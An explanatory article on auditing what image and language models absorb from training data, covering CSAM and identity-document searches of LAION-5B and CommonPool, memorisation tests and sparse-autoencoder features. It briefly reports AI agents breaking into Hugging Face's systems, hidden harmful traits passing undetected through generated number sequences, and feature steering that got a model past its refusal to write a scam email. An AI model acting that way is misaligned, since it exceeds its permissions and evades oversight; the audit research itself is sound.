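# Using a model's internal features to audit what it absorbed from its training data

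## What it means for a model to absorb content, and what an audit must show

Developers train image generators and language models on enormous collections of pictures and text, mostly scraped from the web. Nobody looks through such a collection in full. It may contain illegal images, scans of private documents, or examples that an attacker planted to give the model a flaw, and a model trained on it may absorb them. A model has absorbed content if that content changed what the model stores, can produce or tends to do. An auditor can look for absorbed content by searching the data, or by examining the model's outputs and the numbers it computes to produce them. Examining the model is harder and the methods are less settled, but it may be the only option when the developer keeps the data secret or the law forbids the auditor to handle it.

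CommonPool is a public list of 12.8 billion web images with their captions, which its curators released in 2023 for research on training image models. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) downloaded a random 0.1% of it for *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* and found passports, driving licences, credit cards, birth certificates and social security numbers. Suppose a developer trains an image generator on the whole list, and a data protection authority asks an auditor whether the generator has absorbed people's identity documents.

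### How a document can change a model

A model consists of adjustable numbers called weights, sometimes billions of them, and training sets their values. To train an image generator of the common "diffusion" type, software adds random noise to an image, the model estimates that noise from the noisy image and its caption, and the software adjusts the weights slightly to improve the estimate. A scanned passport that occurs once in CommonPool contributes one or a few of a very large number of these adjustments. To make a picture, the trained generator starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's prompt.

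Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller collection, such as a few thousand pictures of postage stamps to get a stamp generator. An adapter does a similar job without changing the original weights. The usual version, LoRA, adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W and trains only B and A. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and B and A share an inner dimension of 16, the adapter needs 32,000 numbers instead of a million, so people can share it as a small file.

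An activation is the list of numbers that one layer of the model computes for a given input. A photograph of a passport, for example, might yield 1,000 numbers at the twelfth layer. A direction is a fixed vector with the same number of entries. For an activation h and a direction v, h·v/‖v‖ measures how far h extends along v. If passport scans mostly score near 8 and holiday snaps near 0, the direction tracks something about passports. An embedding is a vector that a model assigns to a whole image or text, so that similar items lie close together. A French passport's embedding lies near a Kenyan passport's and far from a cat's. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, says that searching by embeddings is a little like a reverse image search, but by theme more than by looks.

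### Four questions in one request

The authority's request contains four questions, and an auditor has to know which of them the authority wants settled.

1. Presence: did the training data contain people's identity documents?
2. Memorisation: does the generator store any particular document closely enough that someone could reproduce or recognise it?
3. Capability: can the generator produce identity documents as a kind of image, or tell them from other images?
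4. Influence: does the generator behave differently because those documents were in the data?

Influence is a difference in behaviour between two models, and usually only one of them has been trained. Let D be the training data, S the identity documents in it, and B some measured behaviour, such as the share of prompts for "an official document" that yield a readable passport page. The influence of S is B(model trained on D) − B(model trained on D without S). *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin et al., 2024) describes a counterfactual experiment of this type as the optimal way to learn how many images of a concept a generator needs, but estimates its cost at about $10 million for one concept with 100,000 available images. Auditors therefore mostly estimate influence, for example with influence functions, which use gradients to predict the effect of removing an example.

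Each of the four can hold while another fails. Presence without memorisation is probably the usual case. A scan occurs once in the training data, the weights shift by a tiny amount, and no later test recovers it. Capability without presence is also possible. Even if a perfect filter had removed every identity document, the generator might still draw a convincing one from portraits on plain backgrounds, printed forms and national emblems.

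A model can memorise an image without gaining a general capability. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) describes memorisation in these generators as producing near-identical copies of a training image from its own caption, even when the random starting noise differs. A generator could reproduce one much-copied passport and still fail to draw a passport for an invented person. Influence and capability can also occur separately. The scans may have sharpened the generator's rendering of machine-readable type even though it cannot lay out a passport page. Alternatively, the generator may draw passports well but would have done so without any real person's document, because specimen pages from government websites were enough.

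A model cannot have memorised content, or been influenced by it, if that content was never in its training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) make this point for language models in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, though they count a near-duplicate as the content itself. A sound demonstration that a model memorised some content therefore also shows that the content was in its training data.

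### A capability does not prove exposure

The argument matters most for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Until late 2023, anti-abuse researchers thought that image generators produced abusive pictures only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and harmless photographs of children (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023, *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*). Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, then found known abuse images in LAION-5B, the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. This finding established that the images were present but left open whether the model needed them to produce such pictures. In a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, Thiel writes that the images may not have changed the output drastically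 beyond what combination makes possible, but that their presence "likely does still exert influence". This was a judgement, since nobody had retrained the model without the images.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) set out the argument formally in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. The United States definition of CSAM joins two concepts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A model trained on many images of each concept may still combine them, even if no image in the dataset contains both. Removing only the illegal images is therefore not enough, and a developer who wants to rule out the combination has to remove one of the two concepts from the dataset.

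Their own experiment supports this only indirectly. For legal and ethical reasons they studied a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and trained generators on data automatically filtered to remove images of children. The generators still produced the target within a dozen prompts. But even the best filter missed about 6% of the child images, leaving an estimated 9,800 in the smaller of the two datasets, so these images may explain the result just as well as combination does. Combination also has limits. Creţu and colleagues cite Nichol and colleagues, who filtered all people out of an earlier generator's training data and then could not get it to produce a person by prompting. A capability is evidence that the training data contained the ingredients. The ingredients for a passport are everywhere on the web, so a model's ability to draw a good one is almost no evidence that it was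 trained on real passports.

A specific detail is better evidence than a general likeness. If the generator prints a real person's name beside that person's real document number, combination is a poor explanation. Even then, an auditor can misidentify the source. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, collected the passages it could complete word for word, deleted them from the data and trained again from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Most of these passages had near-duplicates or shorter overlapping fragments left in the data, and others were simply predictable, such as counting sequences. With a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Verbatim output is therefore usually evidence that the model was exposed to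 some version of the text, but not necessarily to the copy the auditor has.

Cooper and colleagues propose running the same test on comparable material that cannot have been in the training data, and claiming memorisation only for scores above that baseline. The baseline can be high. OLMo 2 32B, a language model with public training data, reproduced ten-token endings (tokens are words or parts of words) of Wikipedia passages outside that data about 24% as often as endings of passages inside it. An auditor of the image generator could do the same with passports issued after the developer collected the images.

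### Exposure does not prove absorption

Verma and colleagues avoided the $10 million experiment by comparing concepts that already differed in frequency. They took sets of 400 celebrities, politicians and art styles and estimated how many images of each were in the training data of three Stable Diffusion models. They then generated 1,000 pictures per concept and scored how closely these resembled the real ones. Resemblance jumped at between 200 and 600 training images, depending on the model and the subject. The estimate assumes that every image of a concept contributes equally to what the model learns and that rare and common concepts differ only in frequency, which the researchers concede may not hold in general. Still, a private person whose face appears in one scan is far below any threshold in that range.

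The scan is still not safe. Verma and colleagues measured imitation, meaning that a face or style stays recognisable across varied prompts, but a generator can copy one picture without having learned to imitate the person in it. Duplicates make such copying more likely, and private documents do get duplicated. Of 168 résumés that Hong and colleagues matched to real people, 20 appeared on more than one image-hosting site.

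Researchers disagree about whether models memorise rare examples first or last. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on artificial strings with a known grammar. The models copied strings made of common parts before unusual ones, even when no string occurred twice, and the same pattern appeared with images. But the paper also cites work on classifiers, which memorise outliers late in training, and several studies of language models in which rare texts were over-represented among those memorised. The newer result seems the better guide for image generators. If it carries over to passports, a generator would reproduce the standard layout well before any holder's details, and a rare document with an odd format might leave nothing an auditor could measure.

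Failing to find a trace is even weaker evidence, because a model can store more than it readily produces. In one test on books, Cooper and colleagues calculated that a 50-token passage would count as memorised by the language model Llama 3.1 70B if the model gave it a probability above roughly 10⁻²⁷. At that probability, an auditor would need to sample about 10²⁷ outputs to see the passage once. An auditor who finds no absorbed passports should therefore report the method used and the smallest effect it could have detected.

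### How good a detector is

Most methods end in a detector, whether its input is images or activations. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists helped build a detector for passport pages in leaked files. According to GIJN's *Passports Are Key to Uncovering Offshore Secrecy*, the team estimated that it has 100% recall and 86% precision. The consortium kept the weights private because it feared membership inference, in which an attacker tests whether a particular example, in this case a real person's passport, was in the training data.

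AUROC measures how well a detector separates real cases from others, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random real case above a random other case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A passport detector with an AUROC of 0.9 scores a random passport image above a random other image nine times in ten.

A high AUROC can mislead when the content is rare. Suppose a billion images include 10,000 passports, and a detector catches every passport but wrongly flags 1% of the other images. Its AUROC is at least 0.99, but it raises about 10 million false alarms, so its precision is only about 0.1%.

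### What access each method needs

The methods differ in what an auditor needs access to. Probes are simple classifiers trained on activations to detect a concept chosen in advance. Dictionary features come from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that express activations as sums of a few learned directions. Both methods require access to the model's internals but not its training data.

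| What the auditor needs | Methods | Question it bears on most directly | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Search by keyword, image fingerprint or embedding | Presence | The developer; anyone, if the dataset is public |
| Outputs | Prompting the model and inspecting the results | Capability; memorisation, if a copy comes back | Any user |
| Activations | Probes; dictionary features | Capability, mainly recognition | The developer; anyone, if the weights are public; some outside auditors |
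| Weights | Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version; inspecting an adapter | What fine-tuning changed | The developer; anyone, if the weights are public |
| Weights and training data | Influence functions and other attribution methods; retraining without the suspect examples | Influence | The developer; anyone, for the few models with both public |

Whoever holds the weights can compute activations for any input. A developer can also hand over activations and keep the weights.

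Policy papers usually sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they define these categories differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data as part of white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) limits white-box access to the weights, activations and architecture, and puts training data in a separate class, "outside-the-box". An auditor with "white-box access" may therefore still be unable to determine whether the content was in the training data.

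Papers also disagree about how much access regulators have. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, list regulators as having grey-box or white-box access, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* treats an outside regulator who arrives after an incident as the typical black-box investigator. The black-box description seems closer to practice for the largest developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that outside access depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to outputs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, recount that three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026. The researchers could not query the main model involved.

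Complete access may not always be necessary. Goyal and colleagues trained small detectors for three audit tasks, varying the level of access to the model, the number of queries and the size of the detector. For spotting lies by language models, activations from one hidden layer gave most of the benefit available from greater access. For measuring unfairness between groups, more queries and a larger detector helped more than greater access did. None of the three tasks concerned training content, so the result is only a hint that an auditor with one layer's activations could run a useful probe for passports.

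Data can also become inaccessible over time. CommonPool is a list of links, and each user has to download the images. When Hong and colleagues did so in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed, though all of them had worked for the curators two years earlier. An auditor who downloads the images today could miss a passport image that is still in the developer's copy.

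## Auditing the training data directly

An auditor who has the training data can search it to find out whether it contains particular material. Audits of web-scraped datasets begin with software that narrows billions of images to a few thousand candidates. A person with the time and, if necessary, the legal authority then checks those candidates.

Early audits mostly examined text. In 2020 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million small pictures, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane reported racist and misogynistic slurs among its labels. Birhane and other colleagues later examined the lists of image links and captions that LAION, a German non-profit, publishes for training image models. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) summarises their finding that captions in LAION-400M and the English part of LAION-5B often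 contain hate speech. Some people in the field also suspected that LAION-5B contained child abuse images. Thiel told Hendrix that the evidence had remained anecdotal because researchers cannot legally search for such images and must report any they come across.

### How Thiel searched LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a table of about 5.85 billion entries. Each contains an image's link, caption and dimensions, along with a few machine-generated scores, including one for how likely the image is to be unsafe for work. The images stay on the websites that host them. Thiel's audit began in September 2023, after an outsider passed on some suspicious entries. None of them matched a known abuse image, but the tip led the team to develop a proper method.

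The team had access to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image from a link and compares it with known abuse images. By default the service accepted about five links a second, so checking all of LAION-5B would have taken 37 years. The team therefore started with the entries that LAION's own classifier had scored as most unsafe, and also looked for suspicious keywords.

PhotoDNA compares perceptual hashes. To compute one, software typically shrinks an image to a coarse grid and records how brightness changes from cell to cell. Resizing or recompressing the image changes the hash only slightly, so the software treats two images as a match when their hashes differ by less than a threshold. The method can recognise an image only if someone has already reported it and added its hash to the database.

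The team sent the link for each match to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose analysts may lawfully view such material. The researchers viewed none of it, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The analysts removed false matches and noted cases where they could not judge the person's age. This check mattered because the team used the confirmed images as starting points for its next search. Thiel gives the example of a stray photo of a toaster, which would have led the team to other kitchen appliances.

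That next search looked for images similar to the confirmed ones. LAION's data included an embedding of each image, computed by CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. For each confirmed image, the team retrieved the entries with the nearest embeddings. A common measure of nearness for two embeddings a and b is a·b/(‖a‖‖b‖), which equals 1 when they point the same way. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that, in one part of the dataset, the team started from 27 matches and retrieved 2,773 further candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of these, which came from only 43 distinct images, some occurring up to eight times.

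So even this search of the data relied on what a model had learned. Nobody had built CLIP to detect abuse images, yet its embeddings grouped them closely enough to guide the search. But because CLIP is a separate model from Stable Diffusion, the image generator in question, a useful cluster in its embeddings shows what the dataset contains, not what Stable Diffusion absorbed from it.

PhotoDNA could not recognise abuse images that nobody had catalogued. For candidates without a match, the team used a classifier from the child safety organisation Thorn that estimates how likely an image is to be CSAM, even if the image is new. They ran it in a temporary cloud environment and sent the links with the highest scores to the Canadian analysts.

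Finally, the team compared exact hashes, which are fingerprints of a file's bytes that change completely if a single pixel changes. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of child abuse images, provided a database of exact hashes for known material. LAION's metadata already contained hashes of the same type, so the team could compare the two lists without fetching any images. Exact matching misses every resaved or resized copy, but it can check images whose links no longer work.

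### From matches to a rate

The audit found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside parties validated 1,008 of them, as 404 Media reported. The other 2,218 may include real matches, since the Canadian centre confirmed matches only "where possible".

The 3,226 entries are about 1 in 1.8 million of the 5.85 billion in the dataset. This is best read as a minimum for the true rate. A very cautious estimate, counting only the validated entries, is about 1 in 5.8 million. Thiel's report calls its count "inherently a significant undercount" because hash databases are incomplete, the unsafe-image classifier makes mistakes, and the team did not have the original copies of the images.

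Dead links also lowered the count. About 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked. If those had led to abuse images as often as the live ones, the full count would have been about 3,226/0.7, or 4,600. Thiel expects the loss to be larger, because website operators remove abuse images faster than ordinary pictures. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number might be two to five times the number found. This is an informed guess, and no measurement supports the upper end.

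The search had to be targeted because abuse images were so rare. At a rate of 1 in 1.8 million, 1,954 randomly chosen images would be expected to contain about 0.001 abuse images, whereas the neighbour search found 88. A random 0.1% sample of the whole dataset would have contained about three, and an auditor could easily have missed them all.

### The cleaned re-release

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. LAION (2024) reports obtaining 16.2 million hashes of suspected abuse images and links from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and further hashes from Thiel. It matched these against hashes it had computed for its own images in early 2023 and removed 2,236 matching links without opening any of them.

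If LAION had deleted only those links, anyone with both versions of the table could have compared them and obtained a list of links to abuse images. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of other entries, so that comparing the versions would not identify the illegal ones. The research version leaves out entries that had both an unsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious words in the caption, and a stricter version leaves out everything scored above 0.45. About 5.5 billion entries remain.

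LAION and Thiel draw opposite conclusions from their counts. LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on links to potential CSAM known to its partners, since many of the links are probably dead, and says the figure refutes claims of "many thousands". The bound seems reasonable for exact copies of images the partners had already catalogued, but it cannot refute an estimate that also includes altered copies and images nobody has reported. The result also depended heavily on whose list LAION used. The Canadian centre's 14 million hashes produced 1,129 matches, while the Internet Watch Foundation's 2.2 million produced 18. Another organisation's list might well have produced more.

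LAION's notes also show that starting from unsafe scores can miss images. Its summary gives 0.95 as the lowest score among the matches, but its log mentions 92 of Thiel's samples that scored below 0.95. LAION could remove those by their hashes, but an uncatalogued image with a similar score would have stayed in the research version.

### Counting private documents from a sample

Private documents are common enough in CommonPool, the 12.8-billion-image list from the passport example, that Hong and colleagues could estimate their number without finding every case. They examined a random 0.1% sample and scaled up what they found. The sample had 12.8 million entries, still far too many to inspect by hand.

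The researchers first ran text recognition on the images. They then searched the captions and the recognised text with Presidio, a Microsoft tool for finding names, card numbers and similar details. Presidio flagged possible government identification numbers in about 4,100 captions and in the text of about 2,800 images. Many were false positives, because the tool also flags random strings of digits. The researchers therefore treated its output as candidates and counted only what they had confirmed by eye.

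This checking greatly reduced their count of résumés. A keyword search returned 3,770 entries, and the researchers could still download 3,634 of the images. Only 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that was not obviously fake. The researchers then looked for each person online and matched 168 of the documents to a public profile or news article that shared at least three details, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year.

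If a random fraction f of a dataset contains k items of some kind, the natural estimate for the whole dataset is k/f, here 168/0.001 = 168,000. The count of a rare item varies between samples by about its square root, which is 13 for a count of 168. Hong and colleagues used a margin about 2.5 times as wide, or 32 either way, because they were making several estimates at once. Their range is therefore 136,000 to 200,000 images, and "at least 136,000" is its lower end. Even this is conservative, because the keyword search missed some résumés and many real people have no public profile to match. Scaling up the 805 legible documents would give about 805,000.

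The researchers also tested face blurring, a privacy safeguard that CommonPool's download script applies by default using a face detector called SCRFD. The curators knew the detector was imperfect. In their own comparison, it found about 91% of faces, while Amazon Rekognition, a commercial detector, found about 94%. Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, it reported a face where SCRFD had found none. The researchers looked at each one and saw human faces in 854, drawings or cartoons in 357, and no face in 234. Scaling up the 854 images to CommonPool's full 12.8 billion gives an estimate of about 109 million images with missed human faces, with a range of 100 to 119 million. Most of the missed faces were very small, so many of these people may be hard to recognise. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name, which blurring the face would not have hidden.

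The researchers showed that identity documents were present but gave no total. If the developer did train on CommonPool, that would answer the data protection authority's question about presence, but not how many people are affected. Finding no identity documents in the sample would not have shown that the dataset had none. A random 0.1% sample misses all of N documents with probability 0.999^N, which is still about 5% when N is 3,000. An auditor who finds no passports in such a sample can say, with 95% confidence, only that the full dataset has fewer than about 3,000.

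### Fix the dataset or fix the models?

Hong and colleagues use their counts to argue for acting on datasets before models. Users had downloaded CommonPool and its related datasets 2.2 million times. A regulator that started with the models would have to repeat its work for each one, and often could not find out which models to examine. Removing a résumé from the dataset keeps it out of the training data of every model that someone later trains on the corrected version.

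This seems right for future models, but it does little about existing ones, whose weights do not change when a curator edits the list of links. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm was in the models, and at the time knew of no platform that had withdrawn a model because of the LAION-5B findings. Old copies of the lists also stay in circulation. CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, so a link deleted from one may remain in the other.

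Auditors can also trace an item in a dataset back to where it was posted online. Hong and colleagues traced one social security number to a military document that an account in the person's own name had posted on social media. CommonPool had collected the same document from a different image-hosting site, so deleting the original post would not have removed it. People who try to have their data removed can be passed from one organisation to another. When someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, a LAION researcher replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

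### NudeNet and Amazon

Auditors have since found abuse images in NudeNet, a safety dataset of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors. In *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, published in 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported finding nearly 680 images of known or suspected abuse and other harmful material involving minors. That is about 1 in 1,000, some 1,800 times the rate of suspected entries in LAION-5B. The comparison is rough, because the Canadian centre counted a wider range of material. But abuse images are likely to accumulate in a collection of nude pictures from social media and pornography sites. This count is also a minimum, because the centre did not search for material that was new to it.

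NudeNet had been available for download since June 2019, and the centre found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. The centre looked more closely at 50 of them and found that 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier. Some of the tools people use to screen datasets for sexual images may therefore have been trained on abuse images.

Amazon's experience shows that a raw count of matches can be very misleading. *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star in January 2026, said the company had found hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images in data collected for training. Amazon said it had removed them before training and had deliberately set a loose matching threshold, which produced many false positives. According to its transparency report for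 2025, Amazon scanned billions of items and reported 1,098,047 to NCMEC. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 and judged the other 99.6% to be false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports.

The cause was the rarity of real cases, as with the passport detector. Even if "billions" meant only two billion, the scanner wrongly flagged only about 1 item in 1,800. Dividing the original number of reports by the size of the dataset would have overstated the prevalence 250-fold. LAION-5B's 1,008 validated entries are much stronger evidence than a count of unvalidated matches, even though Amazon confirmed more.

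The reports also misled people about what Amazon had found. NCMEC's form has one checkbox for anything involving generative AI. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how journalists and legislators believed for about half a year that the reports were about AI-generated images, though none of them concerned a model's output. The reports were evidence of what was in the data Amazon had collected, not of what its models had seen, because Amazon removed the items before training.

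Other companies also search their training data. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg they had found and reported potential abuse images, while Anthropic said it had reported none from its training data. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 12,000 reports of such finds in 2025, excluding Amazon's. Outsiders cannot calculate rates from these counts because the companies do not publish how much data they scanned or what threshold they used.

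### Where searching the data falls short

Thiel and Hong could do their audits because LAION and CommonPool's curators had published their lists. Many developers have since become wary of saying what they train on, and *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* notes that it is now hard to tell how much current generators rely on LAION's datasets. Secrecy can also make a developer look better than its competitors. Thiel had expected readers to think the findings applied only to open models, and suspected that closed models have the same problem to varying degrees.

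Even when a dataset's list of links is public, links stop working over time, and the failure rate varies with the content. In CommonPool, Hong and colleagues found that links failed slightly more often than average when the caption mentioned a credit card or a social security number, and much less often when it mentioned a résumé. An auditor therefore cannot correct every count for missing images by the same factor. For about 19% of the failed links, the server refused access, but some of those images still opened in an ordinary browser, probably because the websites were blocking automated downloads. The captions of lost images remain in the table, so an auditor can still see that an image described as a passport was once there.

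Legal restrictions on child abuse images protect victims but leave few people able to repeat an audit. According to 404 Media, viewing, searching for or possessing such images is a federal crime in the United States, even by accident. Researchers there depend on partners with special status. The Canadian centre can verify images, the Internet Watch Foundation has an agreement with British prosecutors, and two researchers at Purdue University work as deputised law enforcement officers in a secured facility. LAION never opened the links it removed, so it cannot say how many led to illegal images. It points out that no third party has checked Thiel's figure of 1,008 since publication.

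A filter also has to recognise content that no database lists, and automated classifiers miss some of it. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 ways of finding images of children, including caption keywords, language models, models that answer questions about pictures, and software that estimates age from faces. They included drawings and partial views of a child's body, since a generator could learn from those. Combining images with captions worked best, but it was expensive to run and still missed 6% of the images of children. In a dataset with 100 million such images, 6 million would remain after filtering. Models trained on the filtered data also had trouble drawing playgrounds, and produced fewer young women when the prompt asked for a woman or a mother.

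The scores that come with a dataset can be much worse than that. LAION-5B includes an estimate of whether each image has a watermark, which a developer might use to avoid copyrighted pictures. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) tested it on 1,308 random images, 176 of which had a watermark. At the usual threshold, the estimate had a precision of only 34% and a recall of 51%. An auditor who starts from such a score, as Thiel did with the unsafe score, should first test it on a random sample that includes low-scoring entries.

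Better access and better detectors would reduce all of these problems. They would help less with a problem that Cloud and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026, where the data may contain nothing for a human reader to find. The researchers gave a language model, the "teacher", a trait such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the "student", on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then named owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Neither a classifier nor a language model that read the sequences could reliably detect the trait in them.

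The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different original models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, if the two start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. The numbers seem to transmit the trait only to a model built like the one that generated them. Passport scans and other photographs from the web do not carry this risk. But developers often train models on text generated by their own earlier models, and an auditor who searched that text for harmful content could miss a trait that it passes on. The auditor would at least need to know which model generated the data.

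### What developers have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act now requires some of this information. A company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish a summary of the content used to train it. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, the developer names the large public datasets it used and describes private ones in general terms. For data it scraped itself, the developer lists the names of the crawlers, the period of collection, and the top 10% of web domains by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies. The template also covers user data, text and images made by other models, and the measures taken to remove illegal content.

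An outsider can learn most from a named dataset. If the summary for the image generator mentions CommonPool, the authority's auditor can download the list and search it, except for items whose links are dead. A list of domains is weaker evidence, but still useful. Of the 168 résumés that Hong and colleagues confirmed, 134 came from three domains belonging to Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare. A developer that scraped those sites heavily has probably collected résumés too, even if its filters were meant to remove them. The summary will not show whether a particular person's passport was in the data, because it contains no individual files, links or hashes. It also leaves out the smaller domains, where an obscure document may well have been.

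A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their datasets, including whether the datasets contain personal information. Hong and colleagues explain that California's definition of personal information excludes some material that people have made public themselves. A developer whose data contains résumés might therefore answer "no" on the ground that people had posted their own. Hong and colleagues doubt that this defence would work for data scraped in bulk, since a crawler cannot tell who posted a document or for whom. An outsider would still need the data, or some way of examining the model without it, to test the developer's answer.

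## Searching a model with dictionary features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses a model's activations to produce a rough list of the concepts that the model represents. This list helps an auditor who suspects that the model absorbed something unwanted but cannot say what, whereas hashes, keywords and embeddings are useful when the auditor can name the suspect content or already has an example of it.

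### How a sparse autoencoder works

Examining each number in an activation separately mostly fails to identify a model's concepts, because a single number tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than its activations have entries, so it stores each concept as a direction, and the directions overlap slightly. Any one input involves only a few concepts, so its activation should be close to a sum of a few directions from a long list. An SAE is trained to learn that list.

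The first part of an SAE, the encoder, turns an activation x with D entries into M feature values, where M is usually many times larger than D:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second part, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the feature values:

x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and zᵢ measures how active that feature is. Training adjusts the directions, the encoder weights W_enc and the offsets b to minimise the average of

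L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most feature values to zero, and λ sets its weight. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, multiply each zᵢ by the length of dᵢ, since the network could otherwise escape the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions. A common alternative drops the penalty and uses a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest feature values for each input and sets the rest to zero.

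Suppose activations have two entries and the dictionary has three features: "printed text" with direction (1, 0), "portrait photo" with (0, 1), and "passport page" with (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions and no offsets. A passport scan with activation (3, 4) then gets feature values 3, 4 and 5. A top-k rule with k = 1 keeps only the 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction. Using "printed text" at 3 and "portrait photo" at 4 would also reconstruct the activation perfectly, but those values add up to 7 rather than 5, so the sparsity penalty would be higher. An identity card with activation (3, 5) gets feature values 3, 5 and 5.8. The top-k rule keeps only the 5.8, and the decoder returns (3.48, 4.64), with a squared error of 0.36.

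Templeton and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, were among the first to apply the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The dictionaries therefore missed up to 35% of the variance, and nobody knows which concepts the missing part contained.

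### How an auditor would use one

The auditor first has to choose a layer. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. They used the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. Even within one layer, the choice of where to train the dictionary can matter a great deal. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on one layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and counted the features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror. With k = 200, they found 505 in the residual stream and 1,160 in the output of one component of the same layer.

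A dictionary fits only the model and layer whose activations it was trained on. Ready-made ones exist for some open models, such as Google's Gemma 2. Otherwise the auditor has to train one, which takes little compute for a small model. Each dictionary in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) took about 12 hours to train on a single data-centre chip, using 500 million tokens of text. The auditor also has to choose the settings carefully. When Weng and colleagues varied k from 20 to 2,000, the number of safety-related features rose from 366 to a peak of 1,160 at k = 200 and then fell to zero.

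The features in a new dictionary have no labels. To label a feature, the auditor collects the inputs that activate it most and asks a language model what they have in common. A second model then uses the label to predict where the feature will be active on other inputs, and the label is scored by how well those predictions match the feature's actual activity. The scores can be modest, even with the best of three labelling models, for which Weng and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.33. For an image model, a person or another model has to look at the pictures that activate the feature most. If some of them may show child abuse, this raises the same legal problem as searching a dataset.

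An auditor cannot read the labels of millions of features. Templeton and colleagues mostly searched using examples, keeping the features that were active on every prompt about a topic and inactive on unrelated prompts. They fed the model a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge and discarded all features that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. The top remaining feature was one they had already found from text about the bridge. An auditor looking for identity documents could do the same with specimen passports, discarding features that are also active on library cards and printed forms.

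The last step is steering, in which the auditor fixes a feature at a high or low value while the model runs and observes how the output changes. When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Raising a feature for scam emails made the model write a scam email it would otherwise have refused to write. Steering shows that the model's output depends on the feature, but not that the model would behave this way on its own, because the values used are far outside the normal range.

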